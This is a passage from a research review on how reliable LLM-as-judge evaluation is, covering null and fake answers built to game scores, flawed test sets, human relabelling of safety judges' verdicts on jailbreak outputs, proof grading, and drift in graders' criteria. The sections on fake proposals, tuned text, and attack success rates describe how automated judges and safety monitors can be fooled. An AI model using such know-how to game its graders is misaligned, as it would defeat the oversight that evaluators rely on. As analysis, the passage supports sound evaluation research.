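To pass, a judge had to show with 95% confidence that it preferred a copy less than 5% of the time and picked the better answer at least 75% of the time. Both Qwen judges failed the second test under the strict rubric, Qwen3.6 by half a point. With the neutral rubric, gpt-oss-120b comfortably passed the second test but failed the first. It preferred a copy in 2 of 102 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, so the evidence was insufficient to show a rate below 5%. The thresholds are working rules, not estimates of how much harm a mistake does. With the strict rubric, Qwen2.5-32B picked the worse answer half as often but called many more ties.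 This is an improvement if wrong choices are very harmful, but it makes the judge less useful when somebody has to choose.

Usami and colleagues also show why empty answers need a separate count. In an earlier test, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked a winner on all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of blank spaces. The combined failure rate of 67% is misleading because every failure was on blank input, which a harness can reject before the judge sees it. The 80 failures also came from just two prompts, each repeated 40 times, so they are much weaker evidence than failures on 80 different prompts would be.

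Two different answers can also be equally good, but with ordinary text someone has to decide whether they are. Usami and colleagues avoided this problem with 96 small programming tasks. Each had two correct programs written differently and one faulty program, and a checker ran all three on every permitted input. All three judges in this test called every pair of correct programs a tie. They also passed the test of picking a correct program over the faulty one, though the tasks came from only eight simple templates.

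### Fakes aimed at one part of a score

When a total combines several scores, a fake answer can raise one part of it. Sourav, He and colleagues (2026), in *Matter to Mechanism*, present a benchmark in which models propose solutions to problems in battery and materials research. Six automatic measures, each from 0 to 1, make up a weighted total. To see whether these measures are open to gaming, the researchers made 75 fake proposals in each of three styles and compared their scores with those of the originals:

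| Style of fake | Fit to the problem | Detail about the mechanism | Plausibility | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stuffed with jargon | +0.068 | −0.131 | −0.158 | −0.035 |
| Repeats the problem's wording | +0.133 | −0.130 | −0.089 | −0.035 |
| Long but empty reasoning | +0.060 | −0.149 | −0.131 | −0.054 |

All three styles raised the score for fit and lowered the total. Sourav and colleagues conclude that the total is harder to game than its parts, which is true of these styles. But a null response should score close to zero, and these totals fell only slightly. Solutions taken from published papers averaged 0.467. If the fakes started from those, they would still average 0.41 to 0.43, above the best general-purpose system's average of 0.39.

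The measure of fit looks doubtful even without the fakes. The published solutions averaged only 0.110 on it, the lowest of any group, while ChemDFM-8B, a chemistry model, averaged 0.257. Real solutions often introduce ideas that the problem doesn't mention, so the measure may mostly reward shared vocabulary. It makes up a fifth of the total, and none of the three styles was designed to raise fit while keeping the other parts steady.

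### When the test set is faulty

Sets of bad answers can be faulty too. *JudgeSense* tests whether a judge's verdict changes when someone rewords its instructions, and half of its tasks ask the judge to choose the better of two texts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe three errors that led to the withdrawal of their first version:

- The 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks.
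- The correct option always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.
- One prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges with a stable opinion appeared to change their minds.

They rebuilt the set from texts that people had already labelled and found three more errors. The choice of prompt revealed the answer, some responses had contradictory labels, and an attempt to balance answer lengths had made the items differ in difficulty. Every check that wasn't designed to detect a given error had missed it.

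The current version includes the scores of simple rules such as "always answer A" and "pick the longer one", which are easy to compute and informative. In the human votes behind one task, people chose the longer response about 70% of the time, so a judge that scores 70% there may only be comparing lengths. In the search task, Bellibatlu and colleagues count a passage as wrong only if a human assessor rejected it. Many datasets treat any unlabelled passage as wrong, though some of those are good answers that nobody has checked.

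*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an error that produced a convincing false result. Ballı had language models write a right and a wrong answer to each Turkish question, then tested whether three judges could tell them apart. One judge, GLM, was right about 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The drop appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı attributed it to GLM's limited training on languages other than Chinese and English. When he replaced the wrong answers, which DeepSeek had written, with ones from Gemini, GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%. He took this for an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the answers.

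When he read the answers, he found that his program had limited replies to five tokens (short pieces of words), which was enough for a judge's "A" or "B" but not for DeepSeek's wrong answers. Of these, 81% were the start of a phrase like "Of course", 12% were identical to the right answer, and the rest were other fragments. Once he raised the limit and told DeepSeek to leave out introductory phrases, GLM scored 100%. The error had also made DeepSeek, as a judge, seem to prefer plain text to bullet points. It did so only when answers were very short, and chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when they had 16 words or more.

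Ballı concludes that there is an easy automatic check for wrong answers made by a rule, but not for those written by a model. If a program is supposed to change a number in a correct sentence, comparing the sentence before and after shows whether it did. In his demonstration with 50 sentences, he made the program skip 20 of the changes, and the comparison found all 20 omissions.

The contrast seems overstated. The same comparison would have caught the 12% of DeepSeek's answers that matched the right one. Before reading any of them, Ballı also knew that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about forty-five, and he had made this part of his explanation of GLM's weakness. A simple length check would have stopped the project early. Rules are limited too, as he acknowledges, because they produce only the kinds of mistake their designer thought of.

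He advises reading 15 to 20 raw answers from each model, language and prompt before calculating anything, and reporting their length and the share that are fragments or copies. If 30% of the answers are faulty, reading 20 will almost certainly reveal one. If only 2% are, the chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Reading a small sample is therefore likely to catch a broken program but can easily miss scattered labelling errors.

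### What a pass doesn't prove

If a judge rejects all n bad answers in a test, the rate at which it passes bad answers could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For 102 answers this limit is 2.9%, which is high if a model gets many attempts at each item.

Passing a test also shows only that a judge can handle the kinds of bad answer in that test. GPT-4-1106-preview passed when the null response was "Pick me!" but failed badly when someone had tuned the text against it. Testing whether a judge resists deliberate gaming requires a capable person or program to search for its weaknesses, and to search again when the judge or its prompt changes.

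A judge can do well overall and still be unreliable in one area. In their largest test, with 485 items, Usami and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3.5 never preferred one of two identical answers and, with the strict rubric, picked the better answer 79.7% of the time, so it passed both checks. On the items about following precise instructions, however, it picked the better answer only 37.7% of the time.

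Passing with one kind of material or set-up does not show that a judge will pass with another. The judge gpt-oss-120b twice preferred one of two identical copies, both times on material from RewardBench 2, and made no such mistake with the programs. Another judge, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 34% of its verdicts in formatting that the harness did not accept, so Usami and colleagues could not certify it. The judge, the prompt, and the program that reads the verdict need testing together, on the kind of answers the judge will grade.

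A judge that does well on all of these tests still has an unknown error rate on a real leaderboard. Models seldom answer a quiz question with "Sure", and the mistakes in JudgeBench come from one model on questions it could sometimes solve. A judge might reject every invented bad answer and still pass many of the mistakes that current models make, or reject good answers of kinds the tests don't include. To estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake, people have to check its verdicts on real submissions. The errors they find can then be collected into more realistic tests.

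## Human relabelling of judges' verdicts

Safety researchers attack a model with requests it should refuse, and a judge decides whether each output is harmful. The researchers then report the attack success rate, usually the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one output. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 outputs from such experiments that a judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful, so the judge's precision was about 22%.

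The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts must be correct, because the number of outputs reportedly fell with each step up a five-point scale of harm. Only the top three levels count as harmful, so at most 60% of the outputs can be harmful.

### Where the labels came from

The team drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set, and ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest attack sent the plain request repeatedly. Others used programs to rework it, in one case up to 10,000 times. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people saw only outputs that scored above 0.5.

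The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves. Paid workers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the workers' labels, they agreed with 95%. Mistakes at that rate hardly affect the main result. If 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones had the wrong label, the judge's true precision would be about 18%.

The labels record whether a model appears to comply. An output counts as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, or if it complies only partially and adds warnings. The share of flagged outputs that could help someone do harm is therefore probably even lower than 22%.

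### Why judges that had passed earlier tests failed

The 22% figure applies only to StrongREJECT. The team also tested four other judges built to detect harmful content: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would score 50%. On average the judges scored only slightly higher, although earlier studies had found that such judges agree closely with people.

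*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes this to three differences between those studies and real attacks. Attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful outputs that judges learned to recognise (attack shift). Models write differently, so a judge tested on one model's outputs may misread another's (model shift). Some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence (data shift). The effects combine unpredictably. On outputs from plain requests, the HarmBench judge scored 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

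A judge with a badly placed threshold could score near 50% and still rank the outputs well. The team checked for this possibility using the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

However, StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in this test, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. If 90% of all outputs are plain refusals, and a judge recognises every one but gets only 54% of the rest right, its accuracy on all outputs is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.54, or about 95%. The earlier high agreement and the new near-chance scores can therefore both be correct. The difficult outputs matter most because they largely determine the attack success rate, but the paper's comparison with a coin flip doesn't describe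 the judges' accuracy on ordinary outputs. All four judges are specialised detectors, so the result is weak evidence of how well current general-purpose models judge safety.

### When judges share mistakes

People often respond to an unreliable judge by asking several. To see whether agreement is a sign of correctness, the team calculated a concordance score for each output:

concordance = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

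The agreement score depends on the share of judges that call the output harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. For several requests the average agreement score was close to 1, although the judges mostly contradicted the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

The team published a set of difficult cases called JudgeStressTest. They started with a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs and kept the 971 on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. The four judges are bound to score badly on cases selected this way, so the team also ran a leave-one-out test, selecting cases using three judges and scoring only the fourth.

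The four judges tend to be wrong about the same outputs. When the other three were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. When exactly one of the other three was right, the remaining judge scored between 34% and 45%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, each judge would do about as well on these outputs as on any others.

A shared tendency to flag too much could explain most of this pattern, even if the judges don't misread the same details. If four judges each flagged 80% of outputs at random, each would be right half the time on a balanced set. When three of them were wrong together, the output would almost certainly be a harmless one that all three had flagged. The fourth judge would probably flag it too, so its accuracy on such cases would be only 21%. When exactly one of the three was right, the fourth judge's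 accuracy would be 32%. Both figures are close to those of the real judges. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless outputs would help show how much of the pattern comes from flagging too much.

Judges may also react to the same features of style. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges and found that biases, including sensitivity to apologetic wording, can significantly distort verdicts about which source of text is safer.

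Some of the 971 cases may be human labelling errors, because selecting failures concentrates wrong labels, as in adversarial filtering. Harmless outputs are far more common than harmful ones, so if 5% of each kind were mislabelled, about 19% of the outputs labelled harmful would actually be harmless. A balanced set of 2,746 outputs would then contain about 270 wrong labels. A recheck by other people would be sensible before anyone trains or ranks judges on the set.

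### Keeping the requests that are easier to judge

For their other dataset, ReliableBench, the researchers ranked the 100 requests by the judges' average accuracy in classifying the outputs and kept the top 41. Accuracy rose to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Part of this gain is probably luck, because the team seems to have used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement. If all requests were equally hard and each had about 27 labelled outputs, keeping the best 41 would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. But the 41 requests remained easier across different attacks and models, which suggests the gain is not all luck. A stricter test would choose the requests using two models' outputs and measure accuracy on the other two.

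Even at 70% accuracy, the judges get three in ten outputs wrong. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge also provides less information about subtle harms, some of which may be more dangerous than the obvious ones.

### Wrong flags and missed cases

The team corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, an attack that relies on a huge number of attempts had the highest rate before correction and the lowest afterwards, as the theory of false passes under repeated sampling would predict.

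Multiplying by precision makes sense if an experiment stops at the first flagged output. If it collects several for each request, the chance that at least one is really harmful is higher. At a precision of 22%, and with independent mistakes, that chance rises to 71% for five flagged outputs and 92% for ten. The team therefore recommends collecting more than one. False flags on the same request probably resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

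Neither approach accounts for harmful outputs that the judge missed. The researchers labelled only flagged outputs because nearly all the others would have been obvious refusals, and labelling those in large numbers would have used up their budget. But without labels for unflagged outputs, nobody can tell what share of the harmful outputs StrongREJECT caught, and the true success rate of an attack could be higher than the corrected one.

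A small random sample of the unflagged outputs would have helped. If people read 300 and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful. But even 1% can matter. If a judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs with a precision of 22%, 110 of the flagged outputs are harmful, and 1% of the other 9,500 would be another 95.

### A more favourable result, and the case of agents

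Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested judges on 534 labelled entries covering issues such as harmful advice, personal data and factual errors. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches).

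Only 34 of the 534 entries involved successful or failed attacks on a model's safeguards. A judge could score 0.67 on those and 0.98 on everything else and still average 0.96. All the labels also came from one person. The result is good evidence that a capable general-purpose model can classify fairly clear cases, but it doesn't contradict what *A Coin Flip for Safety* found on outputs from deliberate attacks.

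The comparison suggests that the choice of judges matters. Biskupski and Kleber also tested several specialised models, including Llama Guard 3, and all of them did worse on average than a small general-purpose model, partly because they had not been trained for some of the tasks. Asking a judge to review its own first verdict lowered the score for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

The evidence is thinner for agents, which act over many steps and leave long records to grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks, which included agent behaviour. It edited the material in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, and no judge was reliable throughout. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often three judges' verdicts flipped on recorded agent runs. It estimated flip rates between 3% and 4% on one collection of runs, but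 its estimates were much noisier on a smaller one. Such tests can expose an inconsistent judge, but people have to grade a sample of runs themselves to detect one that is consistently wrong.

### A law exam with two sets of marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take an exam that includes writing a judgment on an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official board marked their judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using criteria based on the board's documents and, for reference, a correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

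| Script written by | Total from the board | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, board (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o comfortably passed three scripts that the board failed. It also barely separated them, with marks spanning 5 points where the board's spanned 29. Subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-4o's marks wouldn't correct them, because it overrated GPT-4.1 by 51 points and Bielik by 77. The two sets of marks were much closer on language and style, where the board gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 each time. Board members said the scripts looked like authentic judgments at first glance, and they noticed the errors only when they read closely.

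This is a case study of three scripts and one judge, too small to estimate how often judges fail. Legal restrictions on releasing the exam questions ruled out blind marking, so the board knew that AI had written the scripts and may have marked them more harshly. Bias is unlikely to explain the zeros, because anyone with the statute can check some of the board's objections, such as that the scripts cited articles that don't exist and provisions that don't apply to the case. GPT-4o marked no scripts by human candidates, so the experiment can't show whether it is lenient towards all fluent legal writing or only towards writing by models.

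### Graded mathematical proofs

Judges do much better on mathematical proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs written by six models and graded by 13 experts with experience of olympiads or national selection. About a tenth of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If graders make independent mistakes at a rate p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as a second person would.

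Most disagreements arose when a grader overlooked an error. Two graders can overlook the same error and agree on the wrong grade, so the true error rate is probably higher than 5%. After several hundred proofs, graders began to see a list of possible problems with each proof, written by o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts, which is some evidence that the lists didn't bias them.

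Partial credit is harder to agree on than a pass or fail. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) used 48 candidate solutions with specific planted errors, and two expert graders still differed by more than one point on about 15% of the scores.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used 1,000 proofs that experts had already marked from 0 to 7, counting 6 or more as a pass. All the proofs have grades, including those the judges rejected, so both kinds of mistake are visible. Three inexpensive open models judged each proof with a correct solution beside it. The false pass rates below follow from the published figures:

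| Accept a proof if passed by | Precision | Good proofs accepted | False pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 28% |
| At least two of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% | 16% |
| All three | 85.5% | 77.7% | 7% |

Requiring all three judges to agree gave the highest precision in this test, but about one in seven unanimous passes was still wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have passed only about 3 of the 659 bad proofs (0.10 × 0.18 × 0.28 × 659), but they passed about 45. This gap is clearer evidence of shared errors than JudgeStressTest provides, because nobody had filtered the proofs by a judge's verdict.

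Some of those 45 may be near misses. The prompt allowed only marks of 0, 1, 6 or 7, so judges had to round a proof that deserved 4 or 5, and three judges could easily round it the same way. The human grades may also contain mistakes. Grayzel doesn't claim that the results extend to judging without a reference solution, and the law exam shows that a reference doesn't guarantee reliable judging in other subjects.

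### What 541,000 judgments add

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges with labels from three existing benchmarks. It was not a relabelling study, but it shows how far a judge's performance carries over from one set of labels to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. The judges' scores on MT-Bench are very close, so some of the ranks there are probably due to chance. Scores on JudgeBench vary widely, and the highest, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement, shows how much judges have improved since early 2025.

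Repeating a judgment is a poor test of whether it's correct. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, the share of its verdicts favouring one position was 19 percentage points from an even split. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

The study's main finding is less convincing. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. They report about 0.48. Their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them, so most of the gap probably comes from how the judges handle ties.

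### What published failures add to an average

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one kind of answer, or whether a second judge would catch them. Other researchers can check both if the cases are published. They can also dispute labels they think are wrong and test newer judges on the same cases, which are more realistic than constructed bad answers. The Open Proof Corpus makes labels easier to dispute by including a short justification with each grade.

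However, a set of failures is unfairly hard for the judges used to select it, just as adversarially filtered items are for the model used to filter them. The four judges used to select JudgeStressTest can average at most 25% on it, while a fifth judge that guessed at random would score about 50%. In the hypothetical example where judges flag 80% of outputs at random, 97% of the resulting failure set would be harmless, so a judge that never flagged anything would score 97%.

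A judge's failures are most useful when researchers publish them with the correct verdicts from the same experiment and a labelled random sample of the outputs the judge did not flag. Others can then calculate a new judge's false pass and false fail rates as well as its score on the difficult cases.

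## User studies of how grading criteria change

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and found that several changed their criteria as they went. The researchers named this "criteria drift" and described a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Evaluators usually test a judge against human labels and assume that the labelers knew what they wanted before they started grading, which this study calls into question.

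### A tool that picks checks to match a person's grades

The study was a trial of EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automatic graders for their own applications. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests pass/fail criteria, such as a word limit. The developer edits the list.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a short piece of code or a prompt for a judge.
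3. Meanwhile, the developer marks some of the outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the program picks the candidate that best matches these grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades as a set.

An output fails the set if it fails at least one check. The report card gives two figures:

coverage = bad outputs that fail / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail / all good outputs

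Coverage is 1 minus the false pass rate, and the false failure rate is the same as the false fail rate. EvalGen calculates both by taking the developer's own grades as correct. Its alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate).

An output fails if it fails any one check, so adding a check can raise coverage but can never lower the false failure rate. Four checks that each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs, independently of one another, will together wrongly fail 34% of them. In a test on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. An earlier program that chose its criteria without human input caught 49% of the bad outputs with nine checks and had the same false failure rate.

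### Nine people and 100 tweets

The participants had all built products or company systems on language models. They had up to 40 minutes to make a set of checks for the output of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. They thought aloud as they worked.

Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One said grading revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A third, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

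Shankar and colleagues saw criteria change in two ways. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing.

People can interpret the same written criterion differently, as the rule about hashtags shows. The prompt instructed the model not to extract hashtags as entities, but some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another only wanted the # removed. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades.

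### From "all" to "most"

Two participants used the criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that included an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Six invented outputs show what such a change does to earlier grades. Suppose that a grader switches from "all" to "most" after the third output and doesn't go back:

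| | Extracted entities | Grade under "all" | Grade under "most" | Her actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serena Williams, Nike, Wimbledon | Good | Good | Good |
| 2 | NASA, Florida, rocket | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 3 | Tesla, battery, traffic | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 4 | BBC, Glastonbury | Good | Good | Good |
| 5 | Arsenal, Chelsea, penalty | Bad | Good | Good |
| 6 | coffee, breakfast | Bad | Bad | Bad |

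Outputs 2 and 5 have the same fault but different grades. Now let EvalGen choose between a strict check, which requires every entity to be a proper noun, and a lenient one, which requires more than half:

| Grades used | Check | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "All" throughout | Strict | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| "All" throughout | Lenient | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| "Most" throughout | Strict | 100% | 50% | 67% |
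| "Most" throughout | Lenient | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Her actual grades | Strict | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| Her actual grades | Lenient | 67% | 0% | 80% |

With her actual grades, the two checks tie on alignment. In the study, EvalGen accepted only checks with a false failure rate of 20% or less, so it would choose the lenient one. The report card would then show that the lenient check misses a third of the bad outputs, even though it makes no mistakes by her current standard, because her old grade for output 2 is wrong by that standard.

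The opposite behaviour is harder to notice. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. If the grader in the example did this with output 5, her grades would be identical to those under "all". EvalGen would pick the strict check and show a perfect score, even though she no longer believes in the rule. Consistent grades therefore don't prove that a grader's criteria stayed the same.

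The change to "most" also lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage. That may be a sensible compromise for someone who has to ship a product with that model. In a benchmark, a model that gets every entity right would score no higher than one that gets most of them right.

### How far nine people can take the argument

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. In the preprint, Shankar and colleagues gave people's uncertainty about their own criteria as the main reason for low confidence, but they left this claim out of the published version. The ratings don't clearly support it. The five people who sounded unsure while grading gave an average of 3.6 and the other four gave 4.0, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people. Bad checks are another plausible cause. For some criteria,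 all the code GPT-4 wrote contained the same misinterpretation, so more grading could not have helped.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before grading outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing in longer sessions, because participants were adapting them to particular outputs. They compare this with how courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

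This goes well beyond the evidence. Even in a random sample, five people out of nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%, and these nine had volunteered after a Twitter post about this problem. Most were also grading an unfamiliar task for the first time, which is when we would expect people to change their minds most. Nobody graded long enough to show whether their criteria would settle.

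Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) had similar results in a later study, *Who's Keeping Score?*. They asked 12 practitioners to refine a model's scores for tasks such as sorting patients by urgency or screening job applicants. Participants discovered criteria gradually while looking at outputs, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The result is useful because it came from different tasks and a different tool, but three members of the team had also worked on EvalGen, and each participant had only 25 minutes with the tool.

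### Experts before and after seeing the outputs

In the EvalGen study, most participants saw outputs before writing any criteria, so the study has no clear record of their starting criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria both before and after participants saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help with nutrition or mathematics. Each person worked through three scenarios in their area, such as advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They read the prompt and wrote criteria for a good answer, then saw three models' answers and revised or added to the list. Five language models did the same exercise.

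The experts' first lists of criteria drew on professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar. After seeing the answers, they wrote more about presentation. The dietitians then had an average of 4.2 criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, up from none in the first stage. Lay users had cared about layout from the start. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt at first and the answers later, but these were 2024 models with very simple instructions.

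Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Other criteria seem to have been based on something their writers liked in an answer. After an answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a rule that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal.

Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they were seeing real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where people write rules that suit the few answers in front of them but may not suit others. The two dietitians' rules illustrate the difference. A rule against harmful diets applies to any answer, and the dietitian would probably have agreed with it before reading any. It is less clear that every good answer has to open with a verdict.

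The study can't show whether participants were discovering standards they already held or overfitting to the answers they saw. All three groups' criteria became more alike in the second stage, but everyone working on a scenario had seen the same three answers, so this would happen in either case. The researchers also asked participants to refine or add criteria, and nobody got extra time without seeing any answers, so some additions may just be second thoughts. A better test would show different answers to two halves of the group. If both halves added much the same criteria, they would probably be discovering standards they already held, but if each half's criteria followed the answers it saw, overfitting would be the better explanation.

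Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, return later to look for errors and omissions. This seems sensible, but they haven't tested whether it produces more reliable scores.

### Teachers revise their rubrics too

Teachers have long dealt with changing grading criteria. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on Gradescope, a system for marking handwritten work, which observed that instructors often update their rubrics as they find common errors. Szymanski and colleagues cite the standard advice in education to write the rubric before looking at any student's work, so that the work doesn't influence the standard. A teacher can combine the two by writing a rubric first, revising it when students' work reveals a gap, and then re-marking the work already graded.

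Fitting a rubric too closely to the answers at hand does little harm when a teacher is marking, because the rubric usually has to work only for those answers. Overfitting matters much more for a benchmark, whose rubric also has to grade answers from models that don't exist yet.

### The same idea, three weeks apart

None of these studies asked people to grade the same output twice under the same instructions, so some of the apparent drift could be ordinary inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did this with 63 researchers at Duke University in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. Each rated six research ideas written by a language model and one taken from a published paper, then did so again after a median of 23 days. The published idea was the same both times, and participants didn't know it would reappear. They scored every idea for overall quality and on eight criteria,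 such as originality and clarity.

The study collected 7,938 ratings, but its main evidence on stability comes from 63 pairs of ratings for the repeated ideas. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same score twice. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before we could be confident that their opinion had changed.

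Despite the title, the evidence for a shift in one direction is weak. Scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no shift at all. The weights people gave the criteria didn't change significantly either. The study is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their criteria drift, and it can't show whether seeing more ideas caused any of the change.

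Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the model-written ideas for the second round. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, and they concluded that the improvement had disappeared. But the interval for the adjusted change ran from −0.77 to 0.45, which still included the original gain. Subtracting a single noisy rating per person makes the estimate much less precise. Their advice to include repeated controls is good, but several per person would work better than one.

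A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily solve this. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports three rounds of human evaluation in which evaluators reduced complex scoring instruments to simpler impressions and kept their own thresholds for what was good enough. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

### Setting a rubric for a benchmark

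Someone who maintains a single product can keep revising the criteria for as long as the product changes. A benchmark has to compare models that people test months apart, so its rubric must stop changing at some point. The studies suggest a procedure for getting there, though none of them tested it as a whole:

1. **Write a first rubric from the tasks alone.** Specialists do this before they see any outputs, and the team keeps a copy.
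2. **Grade a pilot sample.** The outputs should come from several models, weak and strong, so that the rubric doesn't adapt to one model's habits. Graders record every change and the output that prompted it.
3. **Freeze the rubric and date it.** The team decides in advance what will count as a reason to stop revising.
4. **Regrade the early items.** Graders use the frozen rubric, and don't see their old grades.
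5. **Check the rubric on fresh outputs.** These should come from items, and if possible models, that played no part in the pilot.

The pilot sample has to be fairly large. If a kind of error occurs in 5% of outputs, a sample of 20 will include an example only 64% of the time, while a sample of 60 will include one 95% of the time. This also suggests that the team can stop once 60 randomly chosen outputs in a row lead to no change in the rubric, since it can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar outputs would lead to one.

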